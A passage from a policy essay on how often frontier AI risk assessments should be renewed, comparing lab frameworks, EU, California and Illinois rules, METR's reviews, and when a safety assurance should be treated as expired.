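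Both of these triggers depend on the company's judgement and concern a more capable or more dangerous model. A failed safeguard would not trigger a separate analysis under either rule, and Anthropic generally reports such failures in the next risk report. It plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could discover that a report was late, but would not judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

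OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed numbers. In December 2023, OpenAI planned to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for assessing new frontier models, unexpectedly large gains in ability, and changes in use that make an earlier report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. By February 2025, the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability.

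The companies had a fair reason for the change. Anthropic described how to measure effective compute as an open research question, and a multiple of an uncertain quantity can give a false impression of precision. But when a company replaces a three-month deadline with a promise to test "regularly", an outsider can no longer establish that it broke its commitment.

### Rules in law and by outside evaluators

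The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to combining scheduled updates with updates triggered by events. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think their safety case no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools or a serious incident. If they change the model deliberately, they must update the report before releasing the change. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

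The six-month rule has exceptions, including one for a model that has not changed. That exception is reasonable for a risk that depends only on the model. It is less reasonable for hacking or biological weapons, because attackers can learn to get more out of the same model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

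| Rule | Longest interval | Events that require a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Three months | Fourfold effective compute |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Six months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold effective compute |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None fixed | New frontier model, unexpected gain, or major change in use |
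| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Regularly" | Possible exceptional increase in ability |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Change in the model or its use, or a serious incident |
| California, January 2026 | Three months for internal use, or another reasonable schedule | New or substantially modified model |
| Illinois, from 2028 | One year for an independent audit | Not part of the audit schedule |

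Annual audits are too infrequent to renew assurances about AI research or hacking capabilities. If models' time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold in a year. Annual audits can still check whether a company runs its tests properly and meets its deadlines, because those practices should change more slowly than the models do.

Outside evaluators have begun to date their work too. METR gave its *Frontier Risk Report* an "assessment window" of 16 February to 16 March 2026 and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year. It assessed companies rather than single models, so a company could not avoid the next assessment by keeping its best model private. The dates show readers which period the evidence covers, but METR did not say when they should stop relying on it.

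Outside review also takes up part of an assurance's life. METR (2026) published its first review of Anthropic's February report on 8 May. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. That is longer than the 83-day safe life in the example with a 90-day response. METR usefully checked Anthropic's reasoning, but by the time it agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, readers needed to know about newer ones.

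### A threshold met in advance

Five days after that review, Anthropic ended one of its own assurances. In August, it had estimated that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two, the level that would meet its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents Anthropic filed while preparing to go public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

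Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies should the company "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that AI could plausibly have caused. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. That judgment is compatible with the decision, which concerned the company's whole research effort rather than a single model.

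When evidence arrives late, a company should end an assurance based on what it expects. A benchmark can show that research has accelerated only after the research has produced a better model, so a company that waits for that result has already lost some of its response time. METR's 60-day lag shortens the safe life in the formula in the same way.

However, outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them, because Anthropic had redacted them. If the acceleration doesn't come, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the decision was a sensible precaution or a poor forecast.

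Anthropic also announced the change where readers of the August report could easily miss it. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who did not follow share filings could have kept relying on the report. An evaluator should post a notice of expiry wherever it published the assurance, and tell anyone it knows has relied on it.

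### Unknown is not unsafe

When an assurance expires, the evaluator stops vouching that the danger is absent, which doesn't mean the danger has increased. IAEA inspectors speak of losing "continuity of knowledge" when they can no longer account for nuclear material. They don't conclude from this that a country has built a bomb, but resuming their visits isn't enough to restore the old assurance, because they first have to find and measure the material again.

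US agencies overlooked this distinction in 2002, when they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme around the time inspectors left.

Acting as if the danger were present can still be sensible. In 2025, Anthropic treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise. This rule put the burden of missing evidence on the company best able to supply it. Such a rule works well for moderately expensive safeguards. It would be harder to defend if every late test forced a company to shut down a widely used service, because the company would then have a strong reason to pass the test whatever the evidence showed.

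The C/L rule suggests that when an assurance expires, people should immediately take the precautions that are cheap compared with the possible loss, and get a new assessment before deciding on the expensive ones. It helps if the original assurance also covered later dates. If an evaluator had put the risk at 2% for the first six months and 10% within 18 months, people whose assurance lapsed after six months would still have a rough figure to use while waiting for the new assessment.

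### Renewal by habit

Renewing an assurance can become routine, as it did when the CIA kept repeating its date of mid-1953 for a Soviet bomb. Defending a familiar conclusion is easier than withdrawing it, which means explaining what changed and possibly causing expensive trouble for colleagues.

The safe-life formula can help show when an evaluator is renewing an assurance out of habit, such as by issuing a new six-month assurance every six months without evidence for a later expiry date. If progress stays on trend, a model measured three months later will be three months closer to the threshold, so the expiry date should not move. Using METR's central estimate, a 131-day doubling time and a response time of zero, the formula gives an expiry date of 3 October 2026. If METR had tested a new OpenAI model in May and found it exactly on trend, the assurance would still have expired on 3 October.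 To justify a later date, an evaluator needs evidence that progress has slowed, that the danger starts at a higher capability level than it had thought, or that people can respond faster.

Anthropic's August report made two of the company's February verdicts less favourable. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. That rating should have expired soonest, since tests that every new model passes can't show how quickly the models are approaching a threshold.

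Assurances that expire very quickly also leave evaluators less time to design harder tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests, so if an assurance lasted only 83 days, evaluators would spend more than a third of their time renewing it. Shorter rounds are possible. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in about two weeks, but it relied on unverified statements from OpenAI to do so. Evaluators would use their time better if they quickly checked the few measurements that would change the expiry date and did a full review less often.
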